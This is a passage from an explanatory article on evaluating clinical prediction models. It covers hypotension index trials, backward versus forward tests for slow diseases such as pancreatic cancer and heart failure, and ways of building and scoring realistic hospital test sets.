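Monard and colleagues then counted only new alarms and new episodes, meaning those with no other of the same kind in the previous hour. An episode followed within 15 minutes for 33 of the 147 new alarms (22%). About one in five of the 174 new episodes had a new alarm in the 15 minutes before it. This second count may be too harsh, because a correct alarm would not count as new if another had sounded 50 minutes earlier. When the researchers required a gap of only three minutes, 31% of new alarms were correct. On either count, the index gave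 much less useful notice than one would expect from a sensitivity of 99.7%.

#### An erratum and a call to start again

The *European Journal of Anaesthesiology* published a pair of articles on the index, labelled PRO and CON. Longrois and de Tymowski (2023, PRO) defended the index as clinically relevant and favoured a physiological approach over a "purely computational debate". Vistisen and Enevoldsen (2024, CON) discussed an erratum that had retracted the main conclusion of a published validation study. They argued that Edwards needs to revalidate or completely redevelop the index so that it predicts better than a free pressure alarm set between 70 and 75 mmHg.

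A new model would not necessarily beat that alarm. Michard and colleagues suggest that the pressure wave may lack the necessary information. For example, the wave contains no sign that a surgeon is about to cut into a blood vessel or press on one.

### Whether patients benefit

Like a sepsis alarm, the index could help patients even if it gives staff no new information. An accurate alarm can also fail to help if the treatment does harm or if low blood pressure is not what injures the kidneys. Trials of the index therefore test whether using it helps patients, which is a separate question from whether its predictions are accurate.

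By 2022, four randomised trials had compared care guided by the index with usual care. Three found less hypotension with the index, and the largest found no difference. Enevoldsen and Vistisen note that the favourable results do not show that the index predicts well, since an alarm set to sound at a blood pressure of 75 mmHg might also have made clinicians more attentive. In one trial, patients in the index group also spent more time with high blood pressure, a possible sign of overtreatment.

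#### Kidney injury in 28 hospitals

*Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial at 27 hospitals in Spain and one in Jordan. The trial randomly assigned patients having major abdominal surgery to usual care or to care guided by the index, in which a score above 80 prompted the anaesthetist to consider fluids or drugs. Edwards supplied no equipment for the trial and had no part in running or analysing it.

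| Outcome | Index (459 patients) | Usual care (458 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or severe kidney injury within 7 days | 6.1% | 7.0% |
| Any complication within 30 days | 31.9% | 29.7% |
| Death within 30 days | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Drugs to support the circulation during surgery | 89.1% | 76.9% |

The index group received more drugs but had no clear reduction in kidney injury or any other complication. The trial does not rule out a modest benefit. The researchers designed it to detect a fall in kidney injury from 10% to 5%, but the injury was less common than they expected, and their results are compatible with anything from a 46% reduction in risk to a 49% increase.

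They also did not collect blood pressures during surgery or check in real time whether anaesthetists followed the instructions. It is therefore unclear whether the index failed to reduce hypotension in these hospitals, or reduced it without protecting the kidneys.

#### The trials together

Several of the same researchers combined eight trials, with 1,534 patients in total, in *Impact of hypotension prediction index-guided management on intraoperative hypotension and postoperative outcomes* (Ripollés-Melchor, Zorrilla-Vaca and colleagues, 2025). Four of its eight authors reported receiving fees from Edwards or consulting for it.

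Patients in the index groups spent about 20 fewer minutes with a pressure below 65. The meta-analysis rates this evidence at high risk of bias because the anaesthetists knew each patient's group and could have watched the pressure more closely in one group. The meta-analysis found no significant effect on kidney injury, complications, deaths or length of stay. The large trial contributed 917 of the 1,310 patients in the kidney analysis, so that result is not much of an independent check on the trial.

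More treatment without better outcomes is a concern because drugs that raise blood pressure have side effects. Michard and colleagues cite an estimate that the index is ten times as likely to lead to an unnecessary treatment as to prevent a complication. That estimate depends on how many alarms are false and how many of them clinicians act on, both of which vary widely.

#### Trials with an alarm in both groups

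None of these trials can show whether the index itself reduces hypotension or whether any early alarm would do the same, because their control groups had no matching pressure alarm. Two newer trials address this. *Comparison of a mean arterial pressure alarm to the hypotension prediction index*, published by Mulder, Florax and colleagues in early 2026, describes the plan for one of them, a Dutch trial with 142 patients. The monitor will sound when the index exceeds 85 in one group and when mean arterial pressure falls below 72 mmHg in the other. The researchers will cover part of the screen so that clinicians don't know which alarm they are hearing, and will compare the depth and duration of hypotension between the groups.

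The second trial, at National Taiwan University Hospital, compares the index with an alarm at 73 mmHg in about 100 patients, according to FindATrial's *Comparing two methods to prevent low blood pressure during surgery*. Tundra Space's registry entry, *Comparison Bewteen Intraoperative HPI vs. High Mean Arterial Pressure Threshold*, lists the trial as active but no longer recruiting. Both trials are too small to show whether either alarm prevents kidney injury, but they could show whether the index reduces hypotension more than a pressure alarm does.

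## Diseases that develop over months or years

Developers test blood pressure alarms minutes before an episode and sepsis alarms hours before onset. Heart failure, cancer and dementia develop much more slowly, and papers on them often report that a model detects the disease "one year before diagnosis". That phrase can refer to two different tests, and a clinic could reproduce only one of them.

### What "one year before diagnosis" can mean

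A claim that a model predicts a disease a year before diagnosis may mean that the researchers took people with the disease, went back a year from each diagnosis and ran the model on the record as it stood then, which no clinic can do. Or it may mean that they ran the model on everyone on a fixed date, such as 1 January 2020, and it flagged people who were diagnosed about a year later.

Suppose a clinic runs a model on 10,000 patients on 1 January, with these results.

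| Time of diagnosis | Patients | Flagged on 1 January |
|---|---|---|
| Within the first year | 100 | 80 |
| In the second year | 100 | 60 |
| In the third year | 100 | 40 |
| Not within three years | 9,700 | 970 |

If a test ran this model exactly 12 months before each diagnosis, the measured sensitivity would be about 70%. With one control per case, seven in eight flags would be correct. In the clinic, however, only 180 of the 1,150 flagged patients (16%) are diagnosed within three years, and only about a dozen are diagnosed 11 to 13 months after being flagged.

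The 70% is accurate for patients who are a year from diagnosis, but it misleads a doctor who takes it as a forecast for a flagged patient, because that patient may be diagnosed next month, in three years or never.

*The Use of Deep Learning and Machine Learning*, a review of 20 studies that used long health records, puts both backward and forward tests under the heading "earlier detection". One study predicted psychosis a year before onset, which sounds like a backward test. Another, which sounds like a forward test, used seven years of records to predict heart and circulatory events over the next ten years. The review describes both as detecting disease earlier than clinicians did.

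### Two risk factors for heart attacks

Counting back can also distort how strong a single risk factor appears. Yuan and colleagues examined two published findings about heart attacks, one on a blood protein and one on olive oil.

#### Lipoprotein(a)

INTERHEART, an international case-control study, took blood from people who arrived at hospital with a heart attack and from matched controls. A later analysis of the data found that the patients had higher levels of lipoprotein(a), a protein that carries fat in the blood, and discussed using it to help predict heart attacks. But the study measured patients' levels only at the time of the attack. If those levels had risen just beforehand, a test a few years earlier would not have helped to predict the attack.

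Yuan and colleagues simulated what a forward study might have found. They started from the published levels for Chinese participants and gave each case an invented healthy level from the distant past. They drew a path from that level to the one at the heart attack, and used the level at a random point on the path as the case's measurement. The table shows the strength of the simulated link with heart attacks as a proportion of the original figure. Each range covers three ways of choosing the healthy starting level.

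| Assumed path to the heart attack | Strength relative to the original |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.17–0.52 |
| S-shaped curve | 0.17–0.52 |
| Logarithmic curve | 0.40–0.64 |
| Sudden jump in the first 10% of the path | 0.81–0.90 |
| Sudden jump in the first 1% of the path | 0.98–0.99 |

When levels changed gradually, the link was 17% to 64% as strong as the original. It stayed close to its original strength only when levels jumped at the very start.

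Much of this follows from the assumptions. If a case's level rises in a straight line, it has on average completed half its rise at a random moment, so the link should be about half as strong. The lowest figures come from a method that drew each case's starting level only from controls with lower levels than the case. Future heart attack patients therefore started below the average control, which weakened the link further.

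Nobody measured how people's lipoprotein(a) levels actually changed over time. Because these levels are largely inherited, people prone to heart attacks may have had high levels all their lives. That would resemble a jump at the start, so the original figure would be about right.

Yuan and colleagues answer that levels do vary within a person. Among 7,128 patients in a Boston hospital system who had more than one test, a person's results typically varied by 12 mg/dl, compared with an average level of 49 mg/dl. The link with heart attacks was 52% as strong as with randomly timed readings when the researchers favoured low readings for the cases, and 137% as strong when they favoured high ones.

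This shows that a single reading is imprecise, but not that levels climb as a heart attack approaches, which is the assumption behind the gradual paths. The simulation is therefore better evidence of how large the error in the original figure could be than of its actual size.

#### Olive oil

In a Spanish hospital study, heart attack patients and matched controls reported how much olive oil they had consumed over the past year. Heart attacks were less common among the top fifth of consumers. Another group looked for the same pattern in an Italian case-control study that covered consumption over the past two years, but did not find it.

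Yuan and colleagues tested whether the longer look-back could explain the disagreement. They used the Nurses' Health Study, which has followed the diets and illnesses of American nurses for decades, and matched 3,188 participants who had a heart attack to others of the same age. For each pair, they added up olive oil consumption over the one to four years before the heart attack or a matching date. They repeated each version of the study 200 times.

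With a one-year look-back, olive oil appeared to protect against heart attacks. The effect shrank as the look-back grew longer, and only 41% of the simulated two-year studies found a statistically significant effect. At that rate, two teams that independently ran the same two-year study would disagree about whether the effect was significant 48% of the time (2 × 0.41 × 0.59).

The look-back could therefore account for the Italian result, although the two studies also differed in their participants. Yuan and colleagues go further and call the protective effect an artefact of the method. Their data don't establish that, because a food that protected people for only a few months would produce the same pattern. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to record what healthy people eat and then follow them over time.

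### Heart failure

In heart failure, the heart can't pump blood effectively. About half of patients die within five years, and by the time someone arrives at an emergency department in distress, it is too late to reverse the disease. Early detection is therefore attractive.

Sherman and colleagues cite a 2015 heart failure model by Wang and colleagues when discussing event-based indexing. Ng, Stewart and colleagues (2016), in *Data-Driven Modeling of Electronic Health Record Data to Predict Prediagnostic Heart Failure*, used a 24-month observation window that ended 12 months before diagnosis and concluded that such models can "detect HF 12 months before clinical diagnosis". This is true looking back from diagnosis, since the model separated cases from controls using data at least a year old. But the model doesn't tell a doctor when a flagged patient will develop heart failure.

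Journalists easily lose this distinction when they report such work. Health Data Management's *Sutter Health, IBM making progress on heart failure prediction model* described a project at Sutter Health, a Californian health system where Stewart was chief research officer. According to the article, the model could identify patients at risk up to two years in advance. Readers could reasonably expect the model to pick out which of today's patients will have heart failure within two years.

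The proportion of cases in these datasets adds to the problem. *Using recurrent neural network models for early detection of heart failure onset* (Choi, Schuetz and colleagues) used records from 3,884 cases and 28,903 controls, so 12% of the patients had the disease. A positive predictive value calculated from such data would need correcting for how common heart failure is among a clinic's patients.

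Doctors can also notice something wrong well before the date of diagnosis. They routinely prescribe loop diuretics, which remove excess fluid, for heart failure. *Loop Diuretic Use in the Months and Years Preceding a Heart Failure* (2017) compared 1,288 newly diagnosed patients with 10,319 matched controls and found that people already taking these drugs had 2.44 times the odds of a later diagnosis. Doctors may have been treating some of them for symptoms of undiagnosed heart failure. A model that flags such patients a year before diagnosis may give their doctors little new information, as was the case with many sepsis alarms.

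### Pancreatic cancer

Doctors usually find pancreatic cancer late, when few patients can be cured, and it is too rare for a hospital to scan everyone. A model could select a small group for regular scans.

*A deep learning algorithm to predict risk of pancreatic cancer* (Placido, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used Danish hospital records of 6.2 million patients, 23,985 of whom had pancreatic cancer. Its model ran at many points in each patient's history, rather than at a fixed time before diagnosis. Each time, it used the diagnosis codes recorded so far to estimate the risk of cancer within periods from 3 months to 5 years. A hospital could do the same by running the model whenever it records a diagnosis.

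The best model had an AUROC of 0.908 for cancer within 12 months and 0.879 for cancer within 36 months. Because the researchers tested the model by looking forward from each prediction, they could also report how sensitivity changed with time before diagnosis. At one alarm threshold, the model detected 8% of cancers about a year ahead and 4% about three years ahead. Reporting sensitivity this way shows clearly how early a model detects a disease, and the results here look much more modest than the AUROC.

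#### Codes from the last months

Running the model at every diagnosis code is admissible, but it concentrates the predictions just before doctors find the cancer. The Danish patients together received about 31,800 codes a month in the last three months before diagnosis, compared with about 6,400 a month between 6 and 12 months before. Many of the later codes reflect investigations already under way. In the last six months, the most informative codes included those for jaundice, weight loss, abdominal pain and other tumours of the digestive organs.

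Placido and colleagues recognised that a well-trained doctor would already suspect pancreatic cancer in such patients, so they retrained their models without the codes from the last months before diagnosis.

| Codes removed before diagnosis | AUROC, cancer within 36 months |
|---|---|
| None | 0.879 |
| Last 3 months | 0.843 |
| Last 6 months | 0.829 |
| Last 12 months | 0.827 |

The number of useful alarms fell much more than the AUROC. Placido and colleagues estimated results in people over 50 for a hypothetical programme that would scan the 1,000 people at highest risk out of a million. When the model used all codes, about 320 of the 1,000 it selected would develop the cancer within a year, compared with about 70 when the last three months of codes were removed. They treat 70 as a conservative estimate of how many patients the programme would newly identify, since doctors might already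 be watching many of the others.

Removing these codes is legitimate in training, and it discourages a model from relying on signs that doctors already recognise.

#### The controls' last two years

The treatment of controls is harder to defend. Placido and colleagues excluded the last two years of each control's record, whether it ended with the patient's death or with the end of the dataset in April 2018. They wanted to avoid counting someone with an undiagnosed cancer as healthy.

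For patients without cancer, the dataset excludes predictions from the last two years of their records. If they were still alive in 2018, the cutoff is April 2016, which a researcher can set from the calendar. If they died, the exclusion covers the last two years of life, which nobody can identify in advance. For example, someone who died of liver disease in 2015 may have had jaundice and weight loss in 2014, and a model in clinical use might well have raised a false alarm. The dataset leaves out that prediction but keeps predictions for cancer patients right up to diagnosis. This probably makes the test easier, but the paper doesn't measure by how much.

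The choice of health system mattered more than the removed codes. When the researchers ran the Danish model on the records of American military veterans, its AUROC for cancer within 36 months fell from 0.879 to 0.710. A model trained on the veterans' own records reached 0.775. Some of the same researchers later built a larger model for veterans, using 19,426 cases and about 15.9 million controls. They found that adding prescriptions to the diagnosis codes significantly improved its predictions (Zheng, Khan and colleagues, 2025, *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling*).

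Comparisons between pancreatic cancer models often don't account for these differences in timing. *Diagnosis methods for pancreatic cancer with the technique of deep learning*, a review, reports the Danish model's AUROC of 0.88 next to 0.671 for Park and colleagues' model, which used laboratory tests. The 0.671 applies "at 12 months prior to diagnosis", whereas the 0.88 covers every cancer in the next three years, including those that doctors found within weeks. The laboratory model may be worse, but we can't tell from these two numbers.

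### Models trained on whole health records

Newer models learn from a person's entire medical history and predict many diseases at once. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, which adapts the design of a language model. It treats a life as a sequence of diagnoses, each with the age at which it occurred, and estimates the rate at which each of more than 1,000 diseases will occur next. The researchers trained it on data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a British study of about half a million volunteers.

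The researchers tested the model both backward and forward in time. In the backward test, the model ran on each case's history up to the diagnosis, and the controls were people in the same five-year age band. A stricter version excluded records from a set period before the diagnosis. In the forward test, the model ran on everyone on a fixed date. The researchers then skipped a year and counted the diagnoses in the following year.

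| Test | When the model's information ended | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| UK, backward | just before diagnosis | 0.76 |
| UK, backward | 10 years before diagnosis | 0.70 |
| UK, forward | 1 July 2020, for diagnoses from July 2021 to July 2022 | 0.69 |
| Denmark, forward | 1 January 2016, for diagnoses in 2017 | 0.67 |

Shmatko and colleagues warn that predictions made just before a diagnosis often reflect an acute illness, or doctors refining an earlier diagnosis over some weeks. The AUROC of 0.97 for death comes from testing predictions made this close to the event. Someone just diagnosed with pancreatic cancer is far more likely to die soon than others of the same age, and the model increased its estimate of one such participant's death rate almost ten-thousandfold.

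The forward result is surprisingly low. Predicting diagnoses one to two years after a fixed date gave about the same AUROC as cutting off the data ten years before each diagnosis. The index rule may explain some of this, but the forward test also covered a different period and included only diseases with at least 25 cases. The methods describe no age bands for it. If it compared people of different ages, the model could use age to help predict who would be diagnosed. That would raise its score for most diseases, so the true gap would be larger than 0.07.

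Shmatko and colleagues used the forward test to compare Delphi-2M with established risk scores for heart disease, dementia and death, so the comparison doesn't depend on the easier backward test. Delphi-2M performed about as well as the scores for heart disease and dementia, and better than those for death.

#### Surviving until recruitment

Whole records can also contain information about the future that is unrelated to the disease. UK Biobank recruited most participants between the ages of 40 and 70 and then collected their earlier medical histories, so the years before recruitment are immortal time. Anyone in the data who was 45 in 1995, for example, must have lived until at least 2006, when recruitment began.

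UK Biobank recorded smoking, drinking and weight at recruitment, which is also when deaths can first appear in the data. A model could therefore learn to predict a higher risk of death after someone answers a question about smoking. Shmatko and colleagues reduced this problem by randomly moving the dates of these records up to 20 years earlier or 40 years later. They acknowledge that this probably also weakened the real effects of smoking, drinking and weight in the model.

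#### Ranking diseases instead of patients

*Extending BEHRT to UK Biobank*, a 2026 paper on another whole-record model, reports an AUROC of about 0.95, compared with 0.76 for Delphi-2M. According to the paper, the 0.95 shows that the model ranks the correct diagnosis above the others. Ranking diagnoses is a different task from finding which patients will develop a given disease, and a model can do well at it just by ranking common diseases higher.

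Suppose 30 of 100 patients will develop high blood pressure and one will develop a rare cancer. A model that gives every patient a risk of 0.3 for the first and 0.01 for the second can't tell the patients apart, but pooling all 200 predictions gives an AUROC of 0.78. Pooling predictions from different hours can inflate a sepsis model's AUROC in much the same way. The paper cautions that its model's low estimated probabilities make it better suited to ranking risks than to yes-or-no decisions.

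#### Starting from a visit

A forward design can be simple when a study has a natural starting date. The dementia score *ITU-DESC*, published in October 2026, starts from each UK Biobank participant's first assessment, between 2006 and 2010, and predicts dementia over the next 5 years, the next 10 years or the whole follow-up. The researchers excluded 230 people who already had dementia, as a clinic could. They also excluded 1,296 people who had no follow-up data. A clinic could not make this second exclusion, but it removed only 0.3% of the participants.

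The researchers also ran five older dementia scores on the same test participants. They point out that the published figures for those scores came from different groups of people and different definitions of dementia, so comparing them directly would have been unreliable.

### The best case for a case-control test

The most obvious advantage of case-control testing for slow diseases is that it needs far fewer people when the disease is rare. If 0.15% of people develop a cancer within two years, a forward test needs about 133,000 people to observe 200 cases, while a case-control test with ten controls per case needs 2,200. Rentroia-Pacheco and colleagues prefer whole cohorts in principle but recommend more efficient designs for rare outcomes when the inputs are expensive to collect.

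Another advantage of a backward test is that it can start from this year's diagnoses. A forward test of ten-year risk has to start at least ten years ago, when doctors used different tests and treatments. If a backward test looks back ten years, however, its inputs still come from older records.

Matching cases and controls by age also removes a difference that might otherwise dominate the result, so the test shows whether the model adds any predictive information beyond age. As with Reps and colleagues' dementia model, though, the result is a poor guide to how well the model would rank a clinic's patients of all ages.

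The strongest argument for a backward test is that a slow disease may look much the same from one year to the next. In the Danish cancer data, removing the last six months of codes lowered the AUROC by 0.050, and removing another six months lowered it by only 0.002 more. Delphi-2M's average AUROC fell by only 0.06 when the model had no information from the last ten years before diagnosis. A backward test that uses only data from well before the diagnosis may therefore give a reasonable idea of how well a model ranks people of the same age. The argument is weaker for alarms, since the Danish model's sensitivity halved between one and three years before diagnosis.

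New evidence also supports case-control *training*. In *Cohort Versus Nested Case-Control Design for Prediction Models of Rare Outcomes*, Fan, Azadnajafabad and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of model to predict cancers of the digestive system in younger adults, using two cohort designs and five case-control designs. They tested all the models on a later cohort that represented real use. The table shows which design gave the largest area under the precision-recall curve for each kind of model.

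| Model | Best training design | Precision-recall area on the later cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | cohort | 0.068 |
| Boosted decision trees | case-control, counted back from diagnosis | 0.086 |
| Neural network | case-control, counted back from diagnosis | 0.070 |

The best result came from training data counted back from diagnosis, which agrees with the principle that developers may use outcomes to choose training rows. This result does not support choosing test data the same way, because the case-control designs generally looked better than the cohort designs on their own data, but on the later cohort the ranking depended on the kind of model. The models' raw risk estimates were also much too high on the later cohort. Cases made up about 9% of the case-control training data, but only 0.12% to 0.17% of people in the cohorts developed cancer within two years.

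For heart failure and pancreatic cancer, nobody seems to have published a direct measurement of how index times affect a model's score. Researchers would need to test one trained model on one group of patients, both at a set time before diagnosis and on fixed calendar dates. Delphi-2M comes closest, but its two tests differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect. The Danish registry already contains the records needed to do this for pancreatic cancer. For lipoprotein(a), researchers would need repeated blood samples from the same people in the years before their heart attacks.

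## Building and scoring a test set that matches use

Researchers turning a hospital database into a realistic test set should start with how the model will be used on the ward. If they start with the data, they may be tempted to begin with the event, because it is easy to find.

### From the ward to the table

#### The model's job

The procedure starts with a written description of who will see the prediction, when, and what they can do about it. Suppose a nurse at Ruth Hale's hospital will read a list of sepsis risks for all ward patients at 8 am and 8 pm. She can examine a patient, order blood tests or call a doctor. She gets a new list every 12 hours, so a 12-hour prediction window suits her.

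Under this description, the index rule is to run the model at 8 am and 8 pm for every ward patient whose record does not yet meet the definition of sepsis. The rule is admissible because software could follow it live. A live system starts a prediction either on a schedule, as here, or when triggered by an event such as a new laboratory result (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025, *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*). If a model will run at every new result, its test set needs a row for each one.

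#### Every eligible patient

Hale and Tom Birch both arrived at 8 am on a Monday, so under the rule each has a row at hour 12 and every 12 hours after that. Hale has seven rows, the last at hour 84. Birch has eight, the last at hour 96. Birch never had sepsis, but the rule doesn't depend on onset, so there is no need to invent an onset time for him.

Albu and colleagues also advise selecting patients using only what the hospital knows at the first prediction. For a model meant for heart patients, researchers can select by reason for admission, or start predicting when a patient reaches the cardiology ward, instead of using discharge codes, which don't exist on the day of admission. Albu and colleagues specifically warn against excluding patients who later died.

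#### Inputs as they stood at the time

A row for 8 am may use only what a computer could have read at 8 am, which is often less than the database shows for that time. The table gives examples based on the guide.

| Entry | Time in the database | When a live model could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse checks a wound at about 8:20 am | 8:20 am | 10:13 am, when she types it in |
| Nurse completes a task at 9:12 am | 8:00 am, the planned time | 11:31 am, after her round |
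| Doctor takes a blood culture at 4 pm on Thursday | Thursday, 4 pm | often more than a day later |
| Clerk enters a billing code | often no time at all | usually after discharge |

Albu and colleagues recommend dating laboratory inputs by when the result became available and outcomes by when staff took the sample, since the result describes the patient at that moment. If Hale's culture grows bacteria, the result helps confirm that she was infected on Thursday afternoon, but it can't be an input on Thursday evening because it won't be back yet. When an entry has no reliable time, the cautious choice is to date it to the end of the shift, day or stay.

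Cleaning the data can also create a mismatch. A researcher who corrects typing errors by hand gives the model tidier records than it will get on the ward. Under the guide, corrections are acceptable if software can also make them during live use, using only earlier values.

To catch mistakes in the program that builds the rows, Albu and colleagues suggest processing each stay twice, once with the complete record and once step by step, using only the data that had arrived by each prediction. Both runs should produce the same rows. This check can also expose an inadmissible index rule, provided the program has to find the index times itself. For example, if Hale's record is cut off at hour 68, the program has no onset to count back from. The check can't detect a wrong time in the database, because both runs would rely on it.

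#### Labels, splits and the share of cases

Researchers assign each label by looking forward from the index time, so Hale's first six rows have the same labels as in the earlier 12-hourly example. Her row for hour 84 falls after onset but before her record met the definition, so researchers could report it separately as a late detection. Birch's last window runs to hour 108, but he goes home at hour 100. His row for that window is negative if the outcome is sepsis in hospital, but its label is unknown if sepsis at home also counts. Researchers should decide how to handle these cases, and deaths without sepsis, before they see any scores.

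The test patients should come from a later period than the training patients, as they will in use, and no patient should be in both sets. Patients who appear in both periods should preferably be removed from the training set rather than the test set, because returning patients may be sicker than others and the model will have to make predictions for them. With long prediction windows, the training labels must also be complete before the test begins. A model that predicts three-year risk on 1 January 2022 can learn only from predictions dated 1 January 2019 or earlier, because follow-up for later ones was not yet complete.

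Finally, the test set keeps the real ratio of positive to negative rows, or is weighted to restore it. Developers may balance cases and controls for training, but PROBAST+AI, the appraisal tool by Moons and colleagues, includes a question about whether they then tested the model on data that had not been balanced.

### Scoring many predictions per patient

A test set may hold dozens of predictions for each patient, and there are several ways to count them. In the following example, a model runs every four hours on six patients, from hour 4 to hour 24. Three of them develop sepsis at hour 26. A prediction above the threshold is correct if sepsis begins within 12 hours.

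| Patient | Sepsis | Hours with a score above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A | hour 26 | 16, 20, 24 |
| B | hour 26 | 24 |
| C | hour 26 | 4 |
| D | never | 8, 12, 16, 20 |
| E | never | 12 |
| F | never | none |

One method treats every prediction as a row, which gives 36 rows, nine of them positive (hours 16, 20 and 24 for patients A, B and C). A second method keeps only the highest score from each stay. A third counts the alarms staff would hear if the monitor stayed silent for 12 hours after each alarm. Patient A then sets off one alarm, at hour 16, and patient D sets off two, at hours 8 and 20.

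| Method | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Every prediction | 4 of 10 (40%) | 4 of 9 (44%) |
| Highest score per stay | 3 of 5 (60%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |
| Alarms, with 12 hours of silence after each | 2 of 6 (33%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |

The same predictions give a sensitivity of 44%, 67% or 100%, depending on how they are scored. Scoring by stay counts patient C as detected, even though the patient's only high score came 22 hours before sepsis, outside the prediction window. It also counts only one error for patient D, although the model would have alerted the ward twice.

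The right scoring method depends on how staff will receive the predictions. The nurse who reads a list twice a day sees every prediction, so for her the PPV over all rows is the share of flagged names that will develop sepsis before the next list. If the model interrupts staff with alarms, the number of alarms better reflects what they experience. The highest score per stay shows only whether the model ever flagged a patient, and it favours long records, as the sepsis studies found. AUROC and calibration still require the individual predictions, because counting alarms tests only one threshold.

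*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for evaluating clinical AI, recommends reporting false alarms per unit of patient time, along with the rules for counting them. Its example has four false alarms in six patient-days. At that rate, a ward with 30 patients would have 20 false alarms a day.

The test has to include the silent period after each alarm, because an early false alarm can suppress a correct one. If patient A's score had also been high at hour 12, the alarm would have sounded then, 14 hours before sepsis, and counted as false. The monitor would then have stayed silent at hours 16 and 20 and sounded again only two hours before onset.

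Repeated predictions also make a test look more precise than it is, since rows from one patient tend to be alike. If each patient has m rows and the correlation between them is ρ, the variance of an average is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

times what it would be with independent rows. With six rows per patient and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3.5, so the 36 rows above carry about as much information as ten independent ones. A common remedy is to draw patients at random with replacement, keep all the rows of each patient drawn, recalculate the score and repeat this many times. The spread of the results shows the uncertainty.

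### What a good index rule leaves unsolved

#### Treatment that prevents the event

Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment. Doctors treat 40 of the 60 and prevent sepsis in 30. The other 30 develop sepsis, so the measured PPV is 30%, although the risk without treatment was 60%. The same problem was behind the dispute over unrecorded treatment in the blood pressure studies.

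Both figures are correct, but they measure different risks. A forward test measures risk under the care that patients received, and Yang and colleagues advise researchers to say so. Estimating the risk without treatment requires further assumptions about why doctors treated some patients and not others. Dropping treated patients from the test doesn't solve the problem, because a live system couldn't exclude them.

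A model that works well will make this worse, because once staff act on its warnings, fewer of the predicted events happen and its measured PPV falls.

#### Outcomes that staff look for unevenly

Some outcomes are recorded only if somebody checks for them. Albu and colleagues give the example of delirium (sudden confusion), which a hospital may assess consistently after surgery but inconsistently in other patients.

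Suppose 20 surgical patients and 20 medical patients have delirium, but staff record all 20 surgical cases and only five of the medical ones. A perfect model flags all 40 patients and gets a PPV of 63%, because 15 correct warnings are counted as false positives. A worse model that detects delirium only in surgical patients gets 100%.

Researchers should not restrict the test set to patients whom staff later assessed, because nobody knows at the index time who those patients will be. They can instead test only on wards that check everyone, and limit their claims to such wards. They can also ask experts to review a sample of the unassessed patients' records, but this takes a lot of work and depends on staff having noted signs of delirium. If they do neither, they should describe the model as predicting a recorded diagnosis of delirium. The potassium experiment filled in missing results with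 earlier ones, which probably made its test too easy.

#### Warnings that follow the doctor's own

A model can also predict an event well in advance, even with a perfect score, without giving the doctor any new information. Yang and colleagues prove this with a counterexample in which half of a group of patients will develop a disease. At hour 1, a doctor correctly suspects the disease in each of these patients, which leaves a trace in the record, such as a test order. At hour 2, a model with no other useful information uses these traces to flag the same patients. The disease appears d hours later.

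The model's AUROC is 1, and its lead time is d hours, where d can be arbitrarily large. Yet every alarm comes an hour after the doctor's suspicion. The orders were already in the record when the model ran, so the inputs contain nothing from the future. Running the model at hour 2 for everyone is also an admissible rule.

This is a constructed example with an infallible doctor, so it can't show how often real models behave this way. It does show that a model can have a high score and a long lead time without warning anyone early. There is also evidence that traces of clinicians' activity are highly predictive. In a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays, cited by Yang and colleagues, models that used only administrative data and the care team's activity performed nearly as well as published models that used full records. The first Epic Sepsis Model also performed worse when researchers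 excluded scores produced after doctors had begun to act.

Yang and colleagues split lead time into two parts:

event − alarm = (recognition − alarm) + (event − recognition).

Only the first part, the lead time from recognition, measures how far the alarm was ahead of the clinicians. The alarm at hour 79 of Hale's stay came one hour before onset. That lead time is the sum of −2 hours, because the doctor had already ordered extra blood tests at hour 77, and the 3 hours between that order and onset. If the researchers dated her sepsis to hour 88 instead, the alarm would come nine hours before onset but still two hours after the doctor's order.

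Databases don't record when a doctor first suspected a condition, so researchers need a stand-in for that time. The same alarm can count as early or late depending on which stand-in they choose.

| Stand-in for recognition | Time in Hale's stay | Lead time of an alarm at hour 79 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned blood tests | hour 77 | −2 hours |
| Blood culture | hour 80 | 1 hour |
| Diagnosis code, entered after discharge | after hour 128 | more than 49 hours |

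Even the blood tests came after the first suspicion, because a nurse was already worried at noon, an hour earlier. Tests can also be ordered without any suspicion, as Hale's routine 5 am blood tests were. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the stand-in for suspicion before the analysis, stating how it treats routine orders and patients without any order, and repeating the analysis with other plausible choices.

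A hospital that wants early warnings can then score only the predictions made before the stand-in. The AUROC will probably fall, but the size of the fall doesn't measure how much the doctors' judgement contributed, because removing the later predictions also changes which patients and hours are tested.

Claiming that a model *recognises* a patient's decline before the staff do takes more evidence. Yang and colleagues propose asking reviewers to judge the record as it stood at a series of times, without seeing what happened next. If the reviewers find no clear decline in Hale's record at hour 72 but find one at hour 76, an alarm at hour 70 was a forecast. An alarm between hour 76 and the doctor's order at hour 77 counts as recognising the decline before the doctor acted. An alarm at hour 74 could be either. The method is laborious, and Yang and colleagues do not try it on any data.

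A model that relies on doctors' suspicions would also be least accurate in the hospitals that most need help, because its accuracy depends on the doctors'. In another constructed example from the paper, the same model is right 90% of the time where doctors' suspicions are right 90% of the time, and 60% of the time where they are right 60% of the time.

### Running the model silently

Before showing predictions to staff, a hospital can run the model on current patients and keep the results hidden. The system then sets each index time before anyone knows the outcome, and the model uses only the data that had arrived by then, with its gaps and delays. Since nobody sees the alarms, they can't change the treatment, the tests doctors order or when doctors suspect a problem. But treatment that would have happened anyway can still prevent the event.

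*Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals* (Sun, Depraetere and colleagues, 2022) reports a live test of models for predicting delirium, sepsis and sudden kidney injury at three German hospitals, although staff could see the predictions. The models often ran when new laboratory results arrived. The table shows the AUROC averaged across the three conditions and three hospitals.

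| Prediction scored | Old records | Live use |
|---|---|---|
| End of the day of admission | 0.830 | 0.831 |
| Day of discharge | 0.948 | 0.942 |

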